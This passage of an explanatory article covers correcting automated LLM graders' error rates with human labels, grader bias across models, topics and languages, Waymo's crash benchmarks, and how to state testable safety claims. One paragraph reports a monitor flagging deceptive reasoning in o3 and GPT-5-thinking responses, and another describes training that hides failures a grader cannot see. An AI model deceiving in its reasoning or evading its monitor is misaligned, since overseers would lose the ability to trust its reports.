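Here n is the number of replies graded only by machine, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of acceptable replies and failures that people have checked. With 100,000 machine grades, 1,000 acceptable replies and 100 failures, the 95% interval around 1.27% runs from about 0.5% to 2.1%. Roughly 96% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the grader's specificity, so grading another million replies by machine would barely narrow the interval. The human labels should go mostly to acceptable replies, about 19 for each failure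 in this example. Uncertainty about the grader's error rates also weakens tests of whether a failure rate is below a safety threshold. In *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tests that had to estimate these error rates did significantly worse than an ideal test that used the true rates.

### Combining many machine grades with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the count without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for any cheap but imperfect prediction. People label a random sample of n replies, and the machine grades both those and N others. For each reply, f is the machine's grade and Y is the human label, with 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable reply. Then

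estimate = mean of f over the N replies − mean of (f − Y) over the n replies

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N)

The second mean measures how far the grader overcounts, and the formula subtracts it from the grader's count. The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, as long as the human labels are correct and both sets of replies come from the same population.

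Suppose people label 2,000 replies and find 25 failures. The grader flagged 20 of the 25 and another 20 acceptable replies, so it counted 40 instead of 25, an excess of 0.75% of the sample. If it flagged 2% of the other 100,000 replies, the corrected rate is 1.25%. The human labels alone give the same rate, and so does the Rogan–Gladen correction, but the intervals differ:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval, in points |
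|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.25% | ± 0.49 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.25% | ± 0.62 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.25% | ± 0.50 |
| Weighted version (PPI++) | 1.25% | ± 0.38 |

The 100,000 machine grades add nothing to the plain version, because the grader made 25 mistakes in the sample, as many as there were failures. The weighted version, PPI++, relies on the machine only as far as it deserves:

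estimate = mean of Y over the n replies + λ × (mean of f over the N replies − mean of f over the n replies)

With λ = 0 this is the human count alone, and with λ = 1 it is the plain version. The best λ in the example is about 0.49, which gives an interval as narrow as one from 3,250 human labels alone. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, and with a well-chosen λ its variance is never larger than that of the estimate from human labels alone.

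A better predictor saves more labelling. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human-labelled images with a vision model, and 449 without it, to show that more than a fifth of the galaxies in a survey have spiral arms.

### Two tests on people's votes

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan–Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They had GPT-4.1-mini predict the votes for six models and compared each model's predicted win rate with its real one. In each of 100 trials, they used a random 10% of the votes to measure the grader's errors and tested the correction on the rest. The uncorrected win rates were biased for all six models. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

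Lee and colleagues also compared the corrected machine count with a count of the same human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, the human count had lower variance for all seven graders they tried. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected count to have lower variance. That accuracy is hard to reach in safety work. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half of all replies are failures, and about 99% when 1% are.

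Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the methods directly in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. They took 414 to 494 votes for each of three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and a rival model, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. They again used 10% of the votes for calibration, and computed 90% intervals for each of 1,000 random splits. Intervals from the raw machine grades contained the true win rate almost always in one case and never in three others. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained it about 90% of the time, as intended.

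PPI++ clearly did better than the other corrections here, but no better than simply counting the human votes. By the standard formula, 40 to 50 human votes alone give a 90% interval about 25 points wide. So the machine grades saved no human work, which agrees with the result of Lee and colleagues. Graders may do better on safety tests than in either study, because spotting many kinds of misconduct is easier than predicting which of two good answers a stranger will prefer.

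### A grader checked only at home

In both studies, the human labels came from the same match-ups as the machine grades. But developers often check a grader once and then use it on new models, topics and languages. Whether that check remains valid depends on what has changed and which figure they reuse.

Suppose the grader still has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, but the true failure rate in the new setting is 5%. It will flag 4.95% of replies. The Rogan–Gladen formula recovers the true 5%, while prediction-powered inference gives 4.2% because it still subtracts the old excess of 0.75 points. Lee and colleagues favour Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer a variant of their prediction-powered inference for such changes. They used it to count plankton in images from 2014 with labels from 2013, when plankton made up a different share of the material.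 Both Rogan–Gladen and this variant assume that the error rates of the grader or classifier stay the same.

*Precision*, the share of flags that are correct, carries over poorly to a new setting because it depends on the failure rate. In AEI's account of OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a monitor flagged deceptive reasoning in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's, with a precision of 81% and a sensitivity of 84%. If the same precision applies to both models, the true rates are 4.6% and 2.0%. But if OpenAI measured the precision on o3 and the monitor's specificity stayed constant, the true rate for GPT-5-thinking would be 1.4%, a larger improvement than the published figures show.

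A grader's sensitivity and specificity can also change with the model it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrate models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider. The grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. The study recommends measuring the error rates separately for every pair of grader and model.

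*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen without separate checks. Fiedler compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw grades | −4.6 | −12.7 |
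| Rogan–Gladen, one check for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate checks | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate checks | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its 95% interval, from −49.3 to −19.4, was entirely on the wrong side of zero. This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, also known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose grades carry no information. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the assumed specificity, and Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Separate Rogan–Gladen checks removed the false certainty but gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ gave the correct direction, but its interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, did not include the true lead.

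Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, and making weaker claims when J is low or the difference is large. But passing this check is not enough. In maths, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still gave the wrong model a significant lead.

A grader's judgments can also depend on the topic. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several graders largely agreed about replies on violence, but in another category one of them marked most replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. A company that checked this grader on violent content and then used it on financial advice might record a large rise in failures that came entirely from the grader.

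Translation alone can change an automated grader's verdict. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave graders the same content in several languages and got inconsistent grades, with the worst results in languages that have little training text. Neither larger models nor multilingual training solved the problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, cites an average agreement across languages of about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It also cites markedly lower agreement between graders and people in Bengali and Odia, a gap that an average over languages can hide. *IndicSafe* (2026) used GPT-4o to grade safety in 12 languages and had bilingual people check 5% of the grades. Kappa was about 0.64 for the whole sample, but a developer can't work out the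 specificity in any one language from that figure, and the worked example shows that half a point of specificity can matter.

A new country may also have different rules, so a question about alcohol can be harmless in one place and unacceptable in another. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested whether graders follow a local policy when given one, in English, French, Japanese, Arabic and Korean, and found that they mostly kept applying their own safety standard.

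Adding more graders helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine carried as much information as about 2.2 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only when shared errors were ignored. They recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure the graders' shared errors. For a new setting, those labels should come from a random sample of replies in that setting.

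### Building the grader's bias into the system

If developers use the machine's grades to adjust a system, they fit it to the apparent failure rate instead of the true one. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, a true failure rate of 0.5% appears as 1.40%, and a true rate of 0.1% appears as 1.08%. A forecast recalibrated on these grades would predict nearly 11 times the real risk for the safer model and make a fivefold reduction in failures look like a drop of less than a quarter.

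Training a model on the grades does more harm, because it changes the model's behaviour. In the worked example with 99% specificity, 987 of the 2,000 flagged replies are acceptable, so almost half of the penalties teach the model to avoid acceptable replies. The grader also approves the 253 failures it misses. If training eliminated only the kinds of reply that the grader flags, the apparent failure rate would fall to zero while about 0.25% of replies were still failures. A new test with the same grader would miss these failures too, so finding them would require human labels or a grader with different errors.

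### When the human labels are unreliable

Both corrections treat human labels as the truth. Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the human labellers catch 90% of failures but wrongly mark 0.5% of acceptable replies as failures. They will record a rate of about 1.4%, and the estimate from prediction-powered inference will approach that rate, rather than 1%, as they add labels. If experts audit the labels, the Rogan–Gladen formula can correct the labellers' rate in the same way as it corrects an automated grader's.

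One objection to such corrections is that people often agree with each other no better than with the machine. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used a four-way label to describe what became of the model's original claim. Kappa for that label was 0.54 between two people and 0.52 between a person and the grader. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to users, agreement was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between people and the grader. That study attributes most disagreements to ambiguous cases rather than a faulty grader, but it compared the two people on only 30 items.

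Equal kappas don't prove that the grader is as good as a person. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, when the two people agreed, the grader matched them in 84% to 96% of cases for most labels, but in only 44.9% for the four-way label. That rate rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the four categories to two, so simplifying the question may help more than improving the grader.

Plain percentage agreement is even less informative. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders from nine providers and warn that this common measure ignores agreement by chance and overstates how well graders tell good replies from bad ones. If 1.25% of replies are failures, a grader that never flags anything agrees with perfect human labels 98.75% of the time.

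Statistical models can adjust for the habits of individual graders. *Skewed Score* (2025) treats each grade as the result of both the reply's quality and the grader's tendencies, such as strictness or a preference for long answers or for its own answers. It fits human and automated graders in the same regression, which shows who is stricter and by how much. The study demonstrates this only on simulated data. The regression also can't show whether the strict grader or the lenient one is right without some grades that everyone accepts.

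Sometimes two conflicting ratings are both correct. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) argues that this is true of many items, because people can reasonably interpret the instructions in different ways. Its examples include toxic language, factual accuracy and threats to physical safety. Reducing such ratings to a majority vote hides the disagreement.

A developer can report a range instead. If all labellers call 15 of 2,000 replies failures and disagree about 20 more, the rate in the sample lies between 0.75% and 1.75%, depending on how one reads the policy. If the limit is 1%, labelling more replies won't decide whether the model meets it. The developer has to rewrite the policy to cover the disputed cases and then have people relabel those cases.

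## Driverless cars entering new cities

A crash is easier to recognise than harassment or bad advice, but a crash count still depends on who files the report and where the car was driving. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes its crash counts and mileage by city. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crash rate per million miles with human drivers' rate on ordinary streets in the same cities.

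The earlier cases mostly compared one model in two settings, while this one compares two kinds of driver in the same city. The gap between their reported crash rates still has three parts. The input part arises because Waymo's cars drive on different streets and at different hours from the average human driver. The measurement part arises because people and companies report crashes under different rules. The model part is the rest, which comes from differences in how the software and people drive.

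### Weighting human crashes by Waymo's streets and hours

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, all of them Waymo employees, calculate how often people would crash if they drove where Waymo drives. They divide each city into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and work out the human crash rate in each one. They then average these rates, giving each cell a weight equal to its share of Waymo's miles:

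dynamic benchmark = sum over cells of (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) / Waymo's total miles

Suppose people crash twice per million miles in a city's suburbs and eight times in its centre. If they drive 70% of their miles in the suburbs, their average is 3.8. If Waymo drives 30% of its miles in the suburbs, its benchmark is 6.2, the average for people driving that mix. A Waymo rate of 5 would then be 32% above the city average but 19% below the benchmark. The method uses Waymo's own mix, rather than the shared population used in the employment case, because the question concerns only the places where Waymo drives.

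Chen and colleagues applied this to police records from 2022 and 21.9 million Waymo miles. The human benchmark for police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles in San Francisco and from 4.31 to 4.91 in Phoenix. The benchmark for crashes with serious injuries rose by 47% in San Francisco but hardly changed in Los Angeles.

The adjustment can also lower the benchmark, as it did for Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco. Most of those miles were in the Sunset, where people crash less than elsewhere in the city, so a comparison with the city average would have overstated Waymo's safety relative to human drivers. The adjustment began to raise the benchmark only after the service spread to busier areas.

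Time of day also matters. Waymo drove 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 pm and 3 am, while people drove 24.1% of theirs in those hours. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the benchmark by 7% for police-reported crashes and by 16% for crashes in which an airbag deployed. Chen and colleagues had to use 2016 traffic data for this adjustment and could not adjust for place and time together.

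In a later study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used hourly traffic data to adjust for place and time together. They found that people driving where and when Waymo does would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver, depending on the type of crash. After this adjustment, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Without it, the reduction would have been 69% to 75%, so ignoring the input mix understates Waymo's advantage.

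### Crashes that nobody reported

The police never hear of about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with non-fatal injuries, according to a federal estimate cited in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023). Companies with driverless cars have had to report far more of their crashes. A 2021 federal order required them to report any contact that caused damage, however slight, until a 2025 amendment raised the threshold. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, the impact changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph.

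Scanlon and colleagues correct the human injury rate for unreported crashes by dividing the number of reported non-fatal injury crashes by the share that people report, about 0.68. This raises the 2022 benchmark from 3.98 to 5.82 in San Francisco, from 1.24 to 1.81 in Phoenix and from 1.54 to 2.26 in Los Angeles.

In Phoenix, weighting the injury benchmark by the streets Waymo drives on multiplies it by another 1.19, to about 2.15. Waymo's latest injury rate there, 0.56, is 55% below the raw police figure, 69% below the figure corrected for reporting, and 74% below the figure with both adjustments. As with the easy and hard cases, the number of percentage points each adjustment contributes depends on which is applied first.

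Underreporting is much harder to correct for in minor crashes. A study that filmed drivers estimated that 84% of damage-only crashes go unreported, compared with another estimate of 60%. The national benchmark for crashes of any severity is 19.8 per million miles using the higher estimate and 8.94 using the lower one. Scanlon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing more serious crashes.

A national correction may also be wrong for a particular city. The federal estimate is that the police miss only 6% of seriously injured people. In San Francisco, hospital records showed that 28% to 39% of people severely injured in motor vehicle crashes had no police report, depending on whether they were pedestrians, cyclists or vehicle occupants. Waymo does not correct its benchmark for serious injuries, so it probably understates its advantage there.

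Another common mistake is comparing a count of crashed vehicles with a count of crashes. Waymo counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so the human figure must count vehicles too. The 5.9 million crashes that US police recorded in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues found several studies that had counted human crashes instead of vehicles, which understates the human crash rate by about 44%.

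The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers, started from the companies' reports instead. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, removed the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they judged only 22% of 736 crashes from several companies likely to have led to a police report. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

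The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. These figures may be too low, because the method leaves out crashes that people should have reported but didn't. Some Californian police forces also report few or none of their damage-only crashes to the state. If the study used regional averages without weighting them by street, applying Chen and colleagues' factor of 1.38 would raise the San Francisco reduction to about 53%.

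In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but its cars had driven too few miles for the difference to mean much. InsideEVs reports that they had covered about 800,000 driverless miles there by January 2025. Human drivers, at about four police-reported crashes per million miles, would have about three crashes over that distance, so one more or one fewer Waymo crash would change the result by about 30 percentage points.

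### What remains after both adjustments

The time-of-day study is the latest peer-reviewed one and covers 127 million miles up to September 2025. Compared with people driving in the same places at the same times, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (95% interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%).

Waymo has since published figures up to June 2026, adjusted for place but not for time. The company shows intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals in the table are approximate. They are calculated from the number of Waymo's crashes, assuming the human benchmark is exact. The table also shows the reduction without the correction for unreported injuries.

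| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles (Waymo; people) | Reduction (95% interval) | Reduction without reporting correction | Serious-injury crashes (Waymo; expected for people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56; 1.95 | 71% (62–78) | 58% | 1; 9.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67; 6.71 | 90% (87–93) | 85% | 2; 33 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86; 2.49 | 65% (55–74) | 49% | 0; 10 |
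| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52; 3.25 | 84% (71–92) | 76% | 0; 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81; 6.44 | 87% (74–95) | 81% | 0; 1.9 |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.67; 3.77 | 82% (79–85) | 74% | 3; 58 |

Driverless cars have driven enough miles in all five cities to show fewer injury crashes. In Los Angeles, the correction for unreported injuries moves the estimate by 16 points, which is more than the distance from the estimate to either end of its interval. More driving would narrow the interval but would not make the correction more certain.

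Waymo has driven too few miles in Atlanta to support a conclusion about serious injuries. It had none there, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. By the rule of three, which the next section explains, Waymo's true rate could be as high as 0.35 per million miles, compared with a human rate of 0.22. Austin is borderline, because Waymo's rate there could be as high as 0.14, compared with a human rate of 0.17. In September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too little in either city.

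The reduction also varies by type of crash:

| Type of injury crash | Expected for people | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the last row includes those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind. Better software can do less to prevent these crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those expected for human drivers. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found no type of crash that Waymo had significantly more often than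 human drivers.

Better driving may not be the only reason for the remaining gap. Waymo's cars sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, but crashes with an airbag deployment fell by the same 82% as injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The cars are also newer than most, but vehicle age explains little of the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. The study used claims instead of police reports, so it also suggests that the large reduction doesn't depend on the correction for unreported crashes.

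The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for estimating how many crashes Waymo prevents today, but an alert and sober driver would be harder to beat. Waymo's time-of-day study, *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), reports that its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than people would have had, with more than half of the difference coming between 8 pm and 4 am. A service that carried mostly daytime commuters would prevent fewer crashes per mile even if it drove just as well.

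### A new benchmark is not new software

Recalibrating Waymo's benchmark for a new city changes the standard its cars are compared against but not how they drive, whereas recalibrating a hospital's risk score changes the predictions doctors see. Waymo can calculate a benchmark for a snowy city from local police and traffic records before it has driven there, but the benchmark doesn't show how its cars will handle snow.

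Changing the driving software for a city affects the model part of the error. The change may reduce crashes, but it also makes the old version's record weaker evidence about the new version.

The human benchmark helps distinguish a change of streets from a change in the software. In San Francisco, Waymo's injury rate fell from 0.70 per million miles in the figures Waymo published for March 2026 to 0.67 in those for June. This is not evidence of better software, because the human benchmark also fell, from 7.25 to 6.71, and Waymo's reduction relative to it slipped from 90.3% to 90.1%. Waymo may have added miles on safer streets, or the human data may have changed.

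### Does the record carry over to the next city?

Waymo bases its safety argument on its approval process and does not claim that its crash rate will be the same everywhere. Before each software release, the company tests the driving system against set criteria and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. If cars that pass this process crash less than human drivers in one city after another, Waymo sees reason to expect similar results in the next. In a statement quoted by EVWire, Waymo called its safety performance "exceptionally robust" despite its expansion to airports and new cities. The results in Austin and Atlanta support that claim for injury crashes.

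It is less clear whether Waymo's injury crash rate or its reduction relative to human drivers should carry over to a new city. Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86 between the five cities, while the human rate varies from 1.95 to 6.71. Suppose the human rate in a new city is 1.5. If Waymo keeps its overall rate of 0.67, it will have 55% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If it keeps its overall reduction of 82%, its rate will fall to 0.27.

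In the published figures for the other four cities combined, Waymo had 15% as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had. Applying that ratio to Los Angeles gives a rough prediction of 24 injury crashes, but Waymo had 58. The same method predicts 14 crashes there with an airbag deployment, and Waymo had 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

The injury forecast may therefore have failed partly because of how cities record injuries. In the raw police data for 2022, San Francisco had 2.2 injury crashes for every crash with an airbag deployment, and Los Angeles had 1.3. San Francisco may have more crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, or its police may record more minor injuries. If police recording explains the difference, the 90% reduction in San Francisco is overstated, and any forecast based on it is too optimistic.

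None of the five cities gets much snow, so the results cannot show how Waymo's cars perform in it. In 2024, the cars stopped operating in heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, while the human figures include crashes in such weather. Chen and colleagues could not correct for this difference because nobody records how many miles people drive in each kind of weather, but they note that such conditions are rare in these cities.

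Freeways are also missing from the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for when there is enough data. Waymo's largest advantage in numbers of crashes is at intersections, and a good record there is weak evidence about merging at high speed.

The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo replies that safety researchers commonly pool versions, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes to analyse. Waymo's growth reduces the problem, since about a third of the miles in the four older cities date from the first half of 2026. Subtracting the March totals from the June totals leaves about 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles, or 0.53 per million, compared with 0.71 up to March. We see no sign that recent versions are worse, but we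 can't tell from this quarter alone whether the software improved or the streets were easier.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether driverless cars have fewer of them than human drivers. Scanlon and colleagues calculated the mileage a fleet would need for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference from the national human rate of 18 fatal crash involvements per billion miles. A fleet with a tenth of that rate would need 340 million miles, and one with half the rate would need 1.45 billion. At its current pace of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would take nearly six more years to reach 1.45 billion, and by then software it no longer uses would have driven most of those miles.

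Human drivers' rate of fatal crashes also differs widely between cities. On surface streets, it is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston, so one national figure would be a poor benchmark for either city.

As indirect evidence, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These simulations show that the software can avoid fatal mistakes that people made in Chandler, but they can't reveal mistakes that only the software would make, or how it would handle conditions that Chandler doesn't have.

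Some failures do not show up in crash rates. Streetsblog SF (2026), which campaigns for public transport and safer streets, points to Waymos that passed school buses, blocked emergency vehicles or parked in bike lanes. A new city may have different rules for such situations, and a car can break them many times before anyone is hurt.

IIHS accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but says the federal reporting system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo was the only company in the IIHS study that published its driverless miles. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates in the cities where they already operate, let alone predict their rates in new ones.

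## What a safety claim for a new setting has to show

Waymo's figures support the statement that, in five cities up to June 2026, its cars had fewer injury crashes than people would have had on the same streets. They don't show that the cars are safe, because nobody could test that statement. A *safety claim* states that a named failure stays below a stated rate in a stated setting. It should also name the version of the system and the date the claim expires, because both the system and the setting will change.

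Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. A testable claim might read: "For adult inpatients at Hospital B, fewer than 1 in 10,000 doses recommended by version 3.2 are more than twice the correct dose. This claim expires on 31 March 2027, or earlier if the hospital changes the software, its laboratory instruments or how staff record weight."

The unit of the claimed rate matters as much as the number. If each patient gets 20 recommendations, a rate of 1 in 10,000 recommendations could mean an overdose for 1 patient in 500. A hospital where the software makes 200,000 recommendations a year could see nearly 20 overdoses while the claim still held. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many the pharmacists catch and how often doctors make the same mistake without the software.

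### What the error analysis contributes

The software's record at the home hospital is evidence only about the kinds of patients that both hospitals treat. If Hospital B has dialysis patients and the home hospital had none, Hospital B must test the software on them separately or leave them out of the claim. Hospital B also needs audited outcomes, so pharmacists would recalculate the correct dose for a random sample of patients, much as people check an automated grader's verdicts.

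Each part of the error needs an interval, and the claim has to hold at the unfavourable end. In the example of the easy and hard cases, the audit's best estimate of the true error rate was 16.5%, with an interval of about 15% to 18%. That supports a claim of "under 20%" but not "under 17%".

A limit on the average error rate can also be met while the patients most at risk face a much higher rate. Suppose 2% of recommendations are for patients with kidney failure, and 1 in 250 of those is an overdose, compared with 1 in 100,000 for everyone else. The overall rate is then about 0.9 in 10,000, which meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, but patients with kidney failure face 40 times that limit. The hospital should therefore state and test a limit for each such group. Testing more groups makes it more likely that at least one bound is too low. With 20 independent groups and a 95% bound for each, the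 chance is 64%.

The final test needs local data that nobody used for recalibration. The guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* calls a random split of one dataset a weak form of validation, because in a large dataset the two halves differ only by chance. Hospital B would learn more by recalibrating on this year's patients and testing on next year's.

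### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose pharmacists check n recommendations and find no overdose. If the true rate is p and the checks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. A claim of less than 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 clean checks. If the pharmacists do find failures, they need more:

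| Failures found | 95% upper bound | Checks needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 105,100 |

The hospital has to choose the number of checks in advance. If it finds an overdose at check 29,000 and the developer repairs the software, the count starts again, because the repaired software is a new version.

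A system can meet the limit and still fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, the chance of 30,000 clean checks is only 22%. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

The checks must also be independent. An error in a patient's recorded weight can affect all 20 of that patient's recommendations. If overdoses always came in blocks of 20, 30,000 recommendations would count as only 1,500 trials, and the bound would be 1 in 500. Missed overdoses also raise the number of clean checks needed, from 30,000 to 37,500 if pharmacists catch 80% of overdoses.

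Evidence from the home setting can reduce the number of checks Hospital B needs, but only with an extra assumption. Suppose the home hospital has 300,000 clean checks, which bound its failure rate at 1 in 100,000. If the error analysis shows that Hospital B's rate is at most ten times the home rate, Hospital B can claim a bound of 1 in 10,000 without running 30,000 checks of its own. The claim then depends on the factor of ten, which is hard to establish for a failure that neither hospital has seen.

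### Sample sizes for calibration

Testing calibration takes fewer cases than testing for a rare failure. The clustered-data guideline cites a recommendation of at least 100 events and 100 non-events, but warns that samples above that size can still give imprecise results. In a review of prediction models for COVID-19, 79% of the published validation studies had fewer than 100 events.

The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected events is roughly √((1 − f)/E), where f is the event frequency and E is the number of events. With 100 events among 1,000 patients, the 95% interval around a ratio of 1 runs from 0.83 to 1.20, so the model could still overestimate or underestimate the average risk by about a fifth. Narrowing the interval to about 5% either way requires nearly 1,400 events among 14,000 patients.

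Newer guidance replaces the fixed minimum with this kind of calculation. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend that researchers decide how precisely to estimate the observed-to-expected ratio, the calibration slope, the AUC and the clinical benefit, calculate the sample size each one needs, and use the largest. Archer and colleagues chose the sample size for their falls model this way.

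Even a precise calibration result is weak evidence about rare severe failures. Suppose that among 100,000 patients with an average risk of 10%, ten take a drug the model has no data on. The model predicts a 1% risk for each of them when the real risk is 90%. This error changes the average prediction by less than 0.01 percentage points, and a random sample of 1,000 patients has about a 90% chance of including none of the ten.

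Engineers look for such cases deliberately, for example by entering a weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms. A search like this can find a failure but can't measure its rate, because nobody knows how often staff make that mistake. The hospital needs both the search, to decide which failures to name in its claims, and random checks, to estimate how often they happen.

### When opposite errors stop cancelling

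A small total error can consist of large errors in opposite directions. If Hospital B's scales read 10% too heavy and the dosing software recommends about 10% too little for each weight, the doses come out nearly right. If the hospital then buys accurate scales, the software underdoses every patient by about 10%. Tests done with the old scales would miss this problem because the two errors cancelled.

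Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, study this problem in projections such as the number of infections at a given vaccination rate. A projection can miss because the model is wrong or because the assumed vaccination rate never came about. They split the gap as follows:

projection − observed outcome = (projection − outcome under the assumed scenario) + (outcome under the assumed scenario − observed outcome)

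The first bracket is the model error and the second is the scenario error. Suppose a model projects 1,000 hospital admissions if half the population gets vaccinated. Only 40% get vaccinated, and there are 1,000 admissions. If half had been vaccinated, there would have been 700. The model error of +300 and the scenario error of −300 cancel, so the projection looks perfect. If half the population gets vaccinated in the next, otherwise identical season, the same projection will be 300 too high.

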